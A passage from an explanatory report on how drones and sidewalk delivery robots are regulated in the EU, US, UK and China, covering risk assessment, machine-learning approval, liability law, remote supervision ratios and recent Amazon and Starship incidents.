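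The operator can then claim credit for reducing the risk. Most people in a suburb are indoors, and an 11 kg drone is unlikely to break through a roof, so shelter lowers the route to class 5. A parachute that reduces the danger of an impact by about 90% lowers it to class 4, if the operator can show that it works. A careful authority might question the parachute credit, since a parachute doesn't help when the drone is low during a delivery.

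SORA scores the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft separately, from *a* (almost none) to *d*. Low airspace over a town, away from airports, starts at *c*. The operator may be able to lower this to *b* with evidence that few aircraft fly there.

Together, the two scores give an assurance level from I to VI, which SORA calls the SAIL:

| Final ground risk class | Air risk *b* | Air risk *c* |
|---|---|---|
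| 4 (shelter and parachute) | III | IV |
| 5 (shelter only) | IV | IV |
| 6 (neither) | V | V |

The level determines how strictly the operator has to meet 17 safety objectives, which include maintenance, crew training and drone design. It also corresponds to a rough limit on how often the drone may go out of control, which is once in 1,000 flight hours at level III and once in 10,000 at level IV. A test program with three drones could show that the design meets the level III limit in about four months, but would need years for level IV.

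Moving from level III to level IV also means that EASA verifies the drone's design, whereas at level III the authority can accept a declaration that the design meets the requirements. In this example, a judgment about local helicopter traffic could therefore determine whether EASA examines the design.

The last part of the assessment is *containment*, which means keeping a faulty drone out of the surrounding area. Under SORA, this area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, which is 5.4 km here, with a minimum of 5 km. The required strength of containment depends on the drone's size, the assurance level, how many people live in that area and whether large crowds gather close to the route. At the stricter containment levels, no single failure may take the drone past its buffer, which usually requires a separate system to end the flight.

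SORA aims for no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. Because this is a rate, the number of deaths it allows rises as a fleet grows. The 1,000-drone fleet in the earlier example flies 1.46 million hours a year, so it could kill one or two people annually and still meet the target. Part 108's cap on the size of fleets with permits is crude, but it makes a company face closer scrutiny as it expands.

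### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom adopted its own version of SORA 2.5 in April 2025. It differs from the original mainly in who checks the evidence. Independent companies approved by the Civil Aviation Authority can assess a drone's design, and the manufacturer can get a mark showing the assurance level the design supports. Operators can then reuse that result instead of each proving the same thing. However, an assessor whose customers are manufacturers has some reason to be lenient, so the authority has to audit the assessors.

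China's national drone regulations, in force since January 2024, generally keep drones apart from crewed aircraft. An operator that wants to fly in controlled airspace normally has to apply by noon the day before. This separation avoids much of the American dispute about right of way, but it requires the state to control low airspace far more tightly than private pilots in the United States would accept.

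Drones of up to 25 kg need no airworthiness approval in China, although they must meet product standards. The company operating them needs a certificate, and pilots of all but the lightest drones need a license. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, typically flies between fixed launch sites and pickup kiosks. Collecting from a kiosk is less convenient than having a delivery dropped in the back yard, but the company can keep the landing area clear, so the drone has fewer decisions to make near people.

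### Who answers for an on-board decision

Suppose a drone has to land early, its software mistakes a picnic blanket for grass, and the drone injures someone. None of these regulatory systems forbids the drone from choosing its own landing spot, but they assign responsibility differently.

| System | Who answers for the flight | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| United States now | The pilot in command and the air carrier | The FAA, through a type certificate or an exemption |
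| Proposed Part 108 | The operating company | The manufacturer, by declaration |
| European Union | The operator and normally a remote pilot | EASA from level IV, often a declaration below it |
| United Kingdom | The operator and a remote pilot | The authority or an approved assessor |
| China | The certified company and its pilot | The authority above 25 kg, product standards below |

European law defines an *autonomous operation* as one in which the remote pilot can't intervene. The operator must then assign the pilot's duties to someone else. But under EASA's guidance, a flight doesn't count as autonomous if a failed link is the only reason the pilot can't intervene. So a pilot can remain formally in charge of a drone that can't receive commands and is choosing its own landing site.

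Part 108 is more realistic about who is responsible. A pilot with 32 drones can't fairly answer for what each one does in its last few seconds, while the company chose the software, the route and the number of drones per pilot. The drawback is that an operations supervisor with no certificate to lose has less personal reason than a pilot to refuse an unsafe flight, and depends more on the employer. The FAA would need to make sure that supervisors can ground the fleet without being punished.

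### Approving learned software

The usual standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, relies on tracing requirements to code. That doesn't work for a neural network, so regulators are working out other kinds of evidence.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and test the network on data not used to develop it. They must also check the version that runs on the aircraft's computer, because compressing a network to fit a small chip can change its outputs. The guidance covers software that assists or works with a person. EASA left more independent software for later.

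For a network that identifies safe landing sites, this takes a lot of data. By the 3/*n* rule, zero errors on 3,000 independent test images would support a claim of at most one error per 1,000 images. To support that claim separately for each of 20 combinations of season, light and ground, the developer would need 60,000 correctly labelled images.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for artificial intelligence distinguishes a network that engineers train and then freeze from one that keeps learning in service. A frozen network is much easier to approve, because the version that flies is the one that passed the tests. If a fleet kept learning, each drone could gradually start to behave in ways that nobody had tested. Companies can still collect data from their drones, retrain the network on the ground and submit the result as an update.

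A developer can also avoid proving much about the network by putting it inside a run-time assurance system, or can fly the whole drone in the FAA's reliability tests. Run-time assurance is the stronger option for keeping a drone inside its corridor, but it doesn't solve the picnic blanket problem, because the monitor would also need to recognize the blanket. Until regulators agree on how to approve a network for that job, an operator can rely less on one by always keeping the drone within reach of a landing site that the operator has checked and closed to the public.

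## Getting approval for ground and service robots

A drone company needs an aviation authority's permission before its first delivery, but most ground robots have no equivalent authority. In the European Union, manufacturers must follow a product safety law but usually certify their own machines. In the United States, states and cities decide whether robots may use the sidewalk, and generally no federal agency approves the design first. Fear of having to pay for injuries therefore puts some of the pressure on ground robot companies to make their machines safe that the approval process puts on aircraft companies.

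### What the EU's Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive on January 20, 2027. It excludes aircraft and road vehicles but covers most sidewalk, hospital and factory robots. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, design the machine to remove or reduce them, and sign a declaration that the machine complies.

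Several of the rules give companies a legal reason to put autonomy on board. A connection that fails, returns or fluctuates must not create a hazard. The machine must still be able to stop, and it must not drop what it is holding. An autonomous mobile machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor is giving it orders. A company would find it hard to defend a sidewalk robot that needed a distant server to detect pedestrians, even if the server was fast.

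An autonomous machine must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, domestic animals and any other obstacle that could make it dangerous. Only detection is possible on a sidewalk.

A remote supervisor may start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its surroundings, directly or through cameras. Steering a robot down the street goes well beyond this and probably falls under the rules for remote-controlled machinery, which must stop "automatically and immediately" if the control signal disappears. Stopping in the middle of a crosswalk could be dangerous, so a robot that people sometimes steer needs enough autonomy to take over and finish crossing.

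Another rule is hard to reconcile with working offline. An autonomous machine with a supervisory function must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. Read literally, this would make a robot halt wherever it lost its link. A more sensible reading is that the robot can't continue its mission unsupervised but may go to a safe place before stopping, since the same law forbids hazards caused by lost connections. Regulators should clarify the rule so that robots don't stop in traffic to comply with it.

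### When an outside body must check the robot

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches." The assessor is a *notified body*, an independent organization that a national government has designated. It can examine a sample design, audit the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each machine individually. If the learned system is built into a robot, the assessment covers only that system.

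Machines with self-evolving behavior must also stay within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. They must not change their own rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while learning. The manufacturer must enable them to record data about safety decisions and keep it for a year.

But the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving." Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance company, argues that the term covers much more than many engineers assume. It could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or any trained neural network, including one that engineers froze before selling the robot.

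| How the robot detects people and stops | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A learned system that keeps learning in service | A notified body |
| A learned system frozen before sale | Disputed |
| A conventional person detector sold separately | The manufacturer if it fully follows the listed standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Conventional software built into the robot | Usually the manufacturer |

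The references to a "learning phase" and to a machine's "intended evolution" support the narrow reading, but the rule's purpose supports the broad one. The rule requires an outside check partly because it is unclear how to assess a new technology. A frozen network is hard to assess too, so a cautious manufacturer would have it checked.

Manufacturers may also avoid outside assessment of learned software by keeping it out of the safety functions. For example, a neural network that chooses the route may not need assessment if a run-time assurance monitor stops the robot. This is a good incentive if the monitor can protect people, but it also gives companies a reason to relabel a learned pedestrian detector as "navigation."

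The machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Anyone who makes a change the manufacturer didn't plan, and that adds enough danger to require new protective measures, takes on the manufacturer's duties. For example, a hospital that bolted an arm onto its delivery robot could legally become that robot's manufacturer.

### How the AI Act applies after the 2026 changes

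The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was going to apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, instead moved machinery to the part of the Act for products with their own safety laws. Only a few of the Act's provisions, such as the rule for classifying a system as high-risk, still apply to high-risk AI in these products.

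The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. They will cover risk management, training data, human oversight, cybersecurity, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Act's rules for AI in other regulated products start on the same day. Its rules for the high-risk uses it lists separately, such as hiring, start earlier, on December 2, 2027.

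AI in a product is high-risk under the Act if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. The disputed meaning of "self-evolving" therefore also affects whether a robot's AI is high-risk. The 2026 law narrows the definition of a safety component, so that software meant only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count as performing a safety function. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, so a company probably can't exempt its robot's steering by describing it as a convenience.

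EUROGIP, a French organization that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the practical benefit is that a manufacturer won't, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act. KAN, the German body that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that lawmakers introduced the change at short notice and that it remained contentious for a long time.

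One set of requirements for each machine is a sensible aim, but it means robots can go on sale for up to 18 months under the new machinery rules before the AI requirements apply. This gap matters more for the quality of the training data than for lost links and learning in service, which the machinery rules already cover. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to limit their liability by basing their risk assessments on current technical standards and also considering the state of science.

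### Safety standards and humanoids in the home

ISO's standards are voluntary, but the EU can give them legal effect. If the EU lists the European version of a standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows that version can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

| Standard | What it covers | Status | Use for a humanoid at home |
|---|---|---|---|
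| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots: mobile servants, wearable assistants and machines that carry a person | 2014 edition; a revision extends it to service robots generally | Covers homes, but isn't built around two-legged robots |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and the sites where they work | New edition in 2025 | Excludes consumer products and service robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | Draft | Deals with balance, but in workplaces |

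One standard covers home robots and another will cover robots that must balance to stay upright, but none is designed for home robots that balance. A factory can mark out the area a falling humanoid could reach and keep people out of it. For a robot 1.7 meters tall, that area is a circle at least 3.4 meters across, which is bigger than many kitchens.

The Machinery Regulation is flexible enough to allow a safe stop for a humanoid robot. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements, so the robot could kneel under power before switching off. But manufacturers lack an agreed test of how quickly it should kneel, or how much force is acceptable if it lands on a toddler.

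A home humanoid might fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is clearly excluded. A humanoid's manufacturer could argue that its robot is a household appliance too, and so avoid the detailed rules on autonomous movement. Regulators could reasonably reply that a 60 kg machine that walks around the house is not a household appliance, but it would be better to say so in writing before families buy these robots.

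American buyers have less protection before the sale. Companies can sell humanoid robots for the home without federal approval, although the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if a robot proves dangerous.

### American limits on weight, speed and right of way

American laws call sidewalk robots *personal delivery devices*. The limits differ so much that it helps to convert them into the energy a robot would carry at its maximum weight and sidewalk speed:

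| Place | Weight limit | Sidewalk speed limit | Energy at both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 100 lb | 5 mph | 113 joules |
| Washington State | 120 lb without cargo | 6 mph | 196 joules |
| Washington, DC | 90 lb without cargo | 10 mph | 408 joules |
| Pennsylvania | 550 lb without cargo | 12 mph | 3,590 joules |

Pennsylvania's law allows a sidewalk robot to have about 32 times as much kinetic energy as one in Los Angeles. Companies may never build a robot with that much energy, but the difference isn't justified, because people in Pennsylvania are no harder to injure. A limit on kinetic energy would make more sense than separate limits on weight and speed, because it would let light robots go faster and make heavy ones slow down.

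Insurance requirements also vary, but Washington State and Pennsylvania both require $100,000 of liability cover, as does Virginia, according to Arlington County's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) in Arlington*. A claim for one broken hip could use up much of that. A company can owe more than the minimum, but a start-up may have little besides its insurance to pay with.

Virginia gives the robots the same rights and responsibilities as pedestrians. Washington, DC's transportation department (DDOT) adds that robots must always yield to pedestrians. Washington's rule is better, because a robot with equal rights wouldn't have to give way to someone with a walking frame. *Sharing Spaces with Robots*, from PBIC, a national information center on walking and cycling, asks planners to ensure that pedestrians and cyclists moving between road and sidewalk don't have to accommodate a robot.

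A robot that stops to yield may still block a narrow sidewalk. Federal accessibility standards set the minimum clear width of a walking route at 36 inches. A 24-inch-wide robot leaves that much on a five-foot sidewalk, but only 24 inches on a four-foot sidewalk, which is too narrow for a wheelchair user to get past.

### Los Angeles and Chicago

The Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021) requires robot delivery companies to carry $1 million of liability insurance plus a $1 million umbrella policy. They must also compensate the city for almost any claim arising from their robots, including claims that the robots blocked disabled people's access. Remote operators need certified training. Each company can base up to 75 robots in each neighborhood council area, initially in no more than three areas.

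On roads and shoulders, the speed limit rises to 15 mph, at which a robot has nine times the kinetic energy it has at the lower limit. The department can lower the limits if collision and injury data justify it, and can end a permit at any time. Since January 2023, the city code (American Legal Publishing, 2023) has backed the permit, insurance and compensation requirements.

The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022) announced a pilot that restricts delivery robots to sidewalks and crosswalks in approved zones. The announcement gave no weight, speed or insurance limits and left the permit terms to the business and transportation departments. About 100 robots were operating in the city in May 2026, according to GRASP Lab, and the program ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. Serve Robotics is still expanding there, and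 CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026) describes its launch in three areas with more than 48,000 residents.

The city said it wanted to find out whether robots could work safely "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users." Josh Robertson, a resident, started a petition to pause the pilot. His campaign asks the two departments to publish their findings on safety and disability access, hold a public hearing and set clear rules, CBS News reported. It had collected over 2,350 signatures and 350 incident reports by December 8, 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). That month, the city added a category for robot complaints to its 311 service line.

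Coco defends its safety record by saying that its robots completed more than a million miles of deliveries before one first crashed into a bus shelter. Serve's Kashani argues that every robot trip replaces a car trip. This is a serious argument, since even a clumsy robot is far less likely to kill someone than a hurried driver is. But some of the trips would otherwise have been made by bicycle, and the robots move part of the remaining danger from the road to the sidewalk.

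Crash rates per mile also leave out blocked sidewalks, which are much of what disabled people object to. On August 31, 2026, several Coco robots clogged a Chicago sidewalk when a "deployment error" made them reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

Los Angeles requires companies to submit a plan for consulting older and disabled people. It also requires a raised sign with Braille on every robot so that blind people can identify and report it, but they can read the sign only if the robot stays still long enough.

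A city can learn a lot about blocked sidewalks from a pilot, but not much about rare injuries. If Chicago's 100 robots each worked ten hours a day, they would log 365,000 hours in a year. By the 3/*n* rule, a year without a serious injury would show only that the rate was below about one in 120,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 2,000 robots would seriously injure about 60 people a year. Chicago therefore shouldn't allow unlimited growth just because a pilot had no serious injuries. It could raise the cap on robots in stages and publish the complaints, stops and injuries at each one.

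When the pilot began, Grocery Dive reported that researchers had concluded sidewalk robots weren't ready for permanent programs. Cities are now exploring whether the robots could help pay for better sidewalks, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026). Wider sidewalks would help everyone, but a city that depends on the robots' fees would find it harder to suspend them.

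### Who pays when a robot hurts someone

An injured person can usually bring two kinds of claim. In a *negligence* claim, they must show that somebody, typically the operator, caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. In a *product liability* claim, they must show that the product was defective. A company that builds and runs its own robots could face both.

American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, which comes from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the loss *L*:

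*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a better on-board detector would cost $300 a year per robot, or $600,000 for a fleet of 2,000, and would prevent 12 injuries a year averaging $80,000 each, or $960,000 in total. Leaving it out would be negligent because it would cost less than the injuries it prevents. These figures are invented, and juries rarely do this calculation. The method is the same as the weighted score in route planning, except that a court sets the price of an injury instead of the company.

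American product liability law varies by state. Someone who blames a robot's design for an injury often has to show that a safer, practical alternative existed. That usually means hiring an engineer to explain how another company's robot would have stopped, which is expensive relative to a claim for a minor injury such as a sprained wrist.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes such claims easier. Member countries must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. The main changes for robots are about software:

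- Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud. Free, open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.
- The manufacturer stays liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury.
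- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or its link to the injury is likely.

Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this. The defense could matter a great deal for neural networks, whose failures often surprise the people who trained them.

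### One robot, offline, and one broken hip

Suppose a delivery robot loses its connection on a busy sidewalk and carries on at full speed. Eight seconds later it knocks down a woman stepping out of a shop, and she breaks her hip. The robot normally relies on a server to identify people, and its small on-board detector missed her.

In an American negligence claim, she would look for evidence that the operator knew the risk. Connection logs might show that robots often lost their connection on that block, and test reports might show that the on-board detector missed people in doorways. If the operator had both, her case would be strong, because the operator could have made offline robots slow down, which would have delayed only a few meals. Blaming the phone network wouldn't help the operator much, since lost connections are foreseeable.

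The operator might reply that she was looking at her phone. Most states would then reduce her compensation by her share of the blame. A few, including Virginia, can deny her any compensation. She could also claim that the design was defective because a robot with reliable onboard detection of people would have been a safer alternative.

In the EU, she could claim against the manufacturer without showing that anyone was careless. Under the directive's introductory text, a product that relies on internet access can be defective if it doesn't stay safe when it loses its connection. The Machinery Regulation also forbids hazards from lost connections, and the court would presume the robot was defective if it broke that rule. She could separately sue the operator for negligence under national law.

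Changing the cause of the accident changes who pays:

| What went wrong | Negligence | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|
| The robot couldn't detect people reliably offline | The operator, if it knew or should have known | The manufacturer |
| An update slowed the on-board detector | Whoever released it without proper tests | The manufacturer, even if the robot was sound when sold |
| The operator ignored a safety update | The operator | Probably not the manufacturer |
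| She stepped out too close for any robot to stop | Nobody | Nobody |

The last row is uncomfortable because the injured pedestrian pays for an accident with a machine she never chose to be near. A legislature could make the operator pay for any injury its robot causes in autonomous mode, regardless of fault. Operators can spread that cost over thousands of deliveries, which a pedestrian can't do, though they would object to paying for accidents they couldn't prevent. The rule would also avoid a long dispute over what the robot detected.

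Without it, that argument depends on the robot's records. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data on safety decisions for only one year, and only for national authorities. The Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue, and a court can order the company to disclose data it still has. Her lawyer should ask the company to preserve the robot's data straight away, because after one year the company could lawfully delete the best evidence of what happened.

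## Supervising the fleet and learning from accidents

An operator needs its robots' records well before any lawsuit, so that supervisors can tell when a machine is in trouble and engineers can stop the rest of the fleet from repeating its mistake. Both jobs get harder as the fleet grows, because each supervisor has less time per machine and each software fault affects more machines.

### What makes a machine call for help

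A sidewalk robot might call a remote supervisor when it has been stuck for longer than a set time, its planner can't find an acceptable path, or a sensor shows it has tipped over. A drone might call when its battery is draining too fast. Supervisors can also step in unasked, for example when a storm is coming or the fire department needs a street.

The designer chooses how uncertain the machine must be before it calls a supervisor. If it calls too readily, supervisors spend their time on harmless objects such as plastic bags and answer serious calls late. But no setting helps with a hazard the machine hasn't detected. The Serve robot that broke a bus shelter in Chicago could not have called about the glass, because none of its sensors had detected it.

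### How many machines one person can watch

Robotics researchers use a simple estimate called *fan-out*:

machines per supervisor = 1 + time between calls / time per call

If a robot works for 20 minutes between calls and each call takes one minute, one person could in theory look after 21 robots. That works only if the robots call in perfect rotation. If the calls come at random and vary in length, some overlap and the robots have to wait:

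| Robots per supervisor | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 39 seconds |
| 14 | 63% | 72 seconds |
| 21 | 87% | 191 seconds |

In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested people on a similar job, redirecting simulated missiles that otherwise steered themselves. People did worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, and also when they were busy more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, 14 robots is sensible in this example and 21 is too many.

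The right ratio of machines to pilots depends on how often the machines call. If each call takes one minute, a pilot watching 32 drones would spend less than 70% of the time on calls only if each drone called no more than about once every 45 minutes. An authority that approves a ratio should therefore also ask for the call rate, including on bad days.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

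Supervisors may also have to spot trouble that the machine has missed, and people are bad at this. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

Real emergencies are much rarer than Mackworth's double steps. If each robot needed an unprompted rescue once in 5,000 hours, someone watching 14 robots would see one about every 45 eight-hour shifts. Operators can stage fake emergencies to keep people alert, as airport security does by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

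Taking control is slow even for someone who is paying attention. In a 2017 simulator experiment, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers needed about 2 to 26 seconds to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. A sidewalk robot moving at 2 meters per second would travel 4 to 52 meters in that time. Those drivers were already behind the wheel, while a remote supervisor first has to work out which robot is in trouble and where it is. Supervisors can free a stuck robot, but they react too slowly to be the main protection against collisions.

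### The queue after a network fault

Suppose ten supervisors look after 140 of the robots in the example, and a cellular fault cuts off 120 of them. Nobody can help those robots during the fault. When the connection returns, all 120 wait for a supervisor to check them before they resume. The supervisors can check ten robots a minute between them, so the last robot waits about 12 minutes.

The queue lasts longer than that because the working robots keep calling too. If *B* robots are waiting, the other 140 − *B* make (140 − *B*) / 20 calls a minute, so the queue changes each minute by

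(140 − *B*) / 20 − 10 = −3 − *B* / 20

Starting from 120, it takes 20 × ln 3, or about 22 minutes, to clear. Doubling the staff would cut this to just under 8 minutes, but most of the extra people would have nothing to do on a normal day.

Changing the order of the queue is cheaper. If six of the 120 robots are stuck in the road and supervisors take calls in the order they arrive, those six wait about 6 minutes on average. If each robot reports its location when it calls, supervisors can answer those six immediately and leave the ones on wide sidewalks until later. Waymo had this problem during the San Francisco power cut, when some of the cars waiting in its backlog were in the middle of intersections.

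### The Huntington Woods crash

On Friday, November 20, 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone delivered a bottle of shampoo to Jim Brennan's back yard in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. As it climbed away, the drone hit a cable, lost a propeller and crashed onto a neighbor's garage. Amazon said nobody was hurt. Brennan recalled thinking before the collision, "It's going to come up under that wire" (Kimmins, 2026, *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*).

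Reports differ on what the drone hit. The local television station's account, *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* (Javed and Schwartz, 2026), says it was a fiber-optic cable, while *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) says it was power lines. Daleo, citing local news, also reported a power line. The likely explanation is that the drone hit a fiber-optic cable and then became tangled in power lines, as described in *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents. According to the entry, the utility had to cut a home's electricity briefly to remove the drone.

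The FAA opened an investigation the following Monday. It is less clear whether the NTSB is investigating. The NTSB told Daleo that day that it was deciding whether to do so, and The Machine Record describes it as gathering information. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* says both agencies are investigating, but that may be looser wording.

A remote supervisor could hardly have prevented this crash. If the cable was 2 meters above the drone and the drone climbed at 2 meters per second (both figures are guesses), the supervisor had one second to stop it. The drone had to avoid the cable by itself, and cables are hard to detect. From 10 meters away, a cable 1 cm thick is only about one pixel wide in a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across 90 degrees. The sensors that check a drop zone also have to point down, but the danger in a climb is overhead.

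The drone must have passed the cable's height on the way down, so it had probably moved sideways before it climbed, or else it had only narrowly missed the cable the first time. Climbing back through the same column of air would be a simple precaution, although wind can push a hovering drone out of that column.

Amazon's tests with a stopped motor or propeller help prepare for a failure in open air. A cable strike can also tip the drone, damage other parts and leave it a few meters from a roof, with no room to recover.

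### Amazon's earlier collisions

Almost the same thing had happened a year earlier. On November 18, 2025, after finishing a delivery in Waco, Texas, an MK30 "clipped a thin, overhead internet cable," Amazon said in Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. The drone then made what Amazon called a safe contingent landing. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB told FLYING that the strike was a "non-action event" below its threshold.

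The threshold is understandable, because the NTSB can't send people to every broken internet cable. But the Waco strike did little damage and revealed a danger that later put a drone on a garage roof. The damage an event causes depends partly on luck, so it is a poor guide to how much investigators could learn from the event. A second strike doesn't prove that Amazon ignored the first, since the company was expanding and could have reduced its rate of cable strikes without eliminating them.

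Two drones hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on October 1, 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*, the crane was up by 8:00 a.m., and its operator felt the first drone hit it at 9:49. The second drone hit while the operator was assessing the first strike.

The crane had been standing for only about two hours, so an old map could explain why the planned route led toward it, but not why two drones failed to avoid it. The second collision was also a failure of fleet supervision. One drone can't detect that the drone ahead has crashed, but a cloud service can detect that it has disappeared and close the route. An MK30 only a minute behind would have been about 1.8 km away, with plenty of room to turn back.

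*NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries, finished its own review and said it would resume them two days after the crash. The federal investigations had barely started. *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that Amazon found no fault in its system and introduced visual inspections for moving obstructions. An inspection at 7 a.m. would have been too early to find this crane standing. The finding of no fault is also not very reassuring, because it suggests that the drones worked as designed and still flew into a stationary crane.

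In February 2026, another Amazon drone hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. DroneXL (2026) describes a resident's video in which the drone lies on a walkway, smoking, with its propellers still moving. This drone apparently kept its propellers turning too long, unlike the two at Pendleton, which cut their power too early. Amazon said it was investigating the cause.

### The lawsuit against Starship

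Starship Technologies runs small wheeled robots that deliver food, many of them on American campuses. In the fall of 2023, one knocked down Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University. According to NBC News' *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), Perez alleges in her lawsuit that the robot crossed in front of her, then reversed into her as she walked behind it. She also alleges that the fall fractured her spine and that Starship failed to operate the robot safely.

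The university's police report supports part of this account. The officer recorded a cut on her arm but no fracture; the lawsuit says doctors diagnosed the fracture later. The report also describes the robot driving away and reversing toward her again while she was still on the ground, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*. A Starship employee told police he wanted to offer her the company's insurance details and promo codes.

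Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer interviewed by NBC News, says Arizona requires a person to monitor these robots remotely. It isn't publicly clear whether anyone was watching this one, or whether its software or a remote operator made it reverse. A monitoring rule protects pedestrians only if it limits how many robots each person watches and requires a record of the source of each command. At a minimum, a robot that has just hit something should stay still until someone has looked through its cameras.

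### What the incident data can show

404 Media learned of the Arizona collision by requesting police records. In the United States, companies generally don't have to report injuries from sidewalk robots to a national regulator, although companies that run driverless cars must report many of their crashes to federal road-safety regulators. City records cover only part of a company's operations. Los Angeles, for example, can tighten its limits in response to collision and injury data, but the 2025 collision between a Serve robot and a mobility scooter happened in West Hollywood, a separate city.

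Drone operators must notify the NTSB if a drone kills or seriously injures someone, or if a drone with an airworthiness approval suffers substantial damage. Part 107 pilots must also tell the FAA within ten days about serious injuries or more than $500 of damage to other property, but the big delivery fleets don't fly under Part 107.

| Source | How an event gets in | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
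| NTSB reports | Serious injury or damage | Near misses such as Waco |
| Incident databases | Usually through the news | Events that no journalist covered |
| Residents' reports | Someone takes the trouble to file one | Places without an organized campaign |
| Company figures | The company publishes them | Whatever the company leaves out |

Databases can also repeat mistakes. The OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, attributes the Pendleton crashes to lidar that mistook rain for the ground. This goes well beyond what the NTSB found. For the Richardson crash, the OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026) lists a small grass fire, while DroneXL reports smoke and sparks but no active fire. The OECD labels both summaries as AI-generated. The Machine Record is more useful here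 because it marks its Michigan entry as based only on press reports.

Reports of the same accident can disagree about whether anyone was hurt. The FAA reported no injuries at Tolleson, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025), but Particle.news cites local reports that one person needed treatment for smoke inhalation.

Official categories aren't always informative either. *Amazon MK30, N265PA, accident occurred on February 21, 2025* (2025) reproduces an NTSB report on a test flight at Pendleton and lists the accident under collisions with terrain or objects. That label would fit a collision with a crane, a cable or an apartment wall, and it doesn't give the cause.

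### Why a count isn't a rate

Kimmins reports that after the Michigan crash, an Amazon spokesman called incidents "extremely rare" and said the company makes nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day. To check whether incidents are that rare, an outsider would need the numbers of crashes and deliveries over the same period. There were at least two crashes into buildings in the 12 months to November 20, 2026, in Richardson and Huntington Woods, according to news reports. But the figure of 6,000 deliveries a day is recent, and the daily average over those 12 months was probably lower.

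| Average deliveries per day | Deliveries in the year | Deliveries per known crash |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 182,500 | 91,000 |
| 2,000 | 730,000 | 365,000 |
| 6,000 | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |

The estimate varies twelvefold depending on the number of deliveries, which Amazon could publish. Chance adds more uncertainty, since two crashes at 2,000 deliveries a day would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 3 million. Starting the year three days earlier would raise the count of collisions from two to three by including the Waco cable strike.

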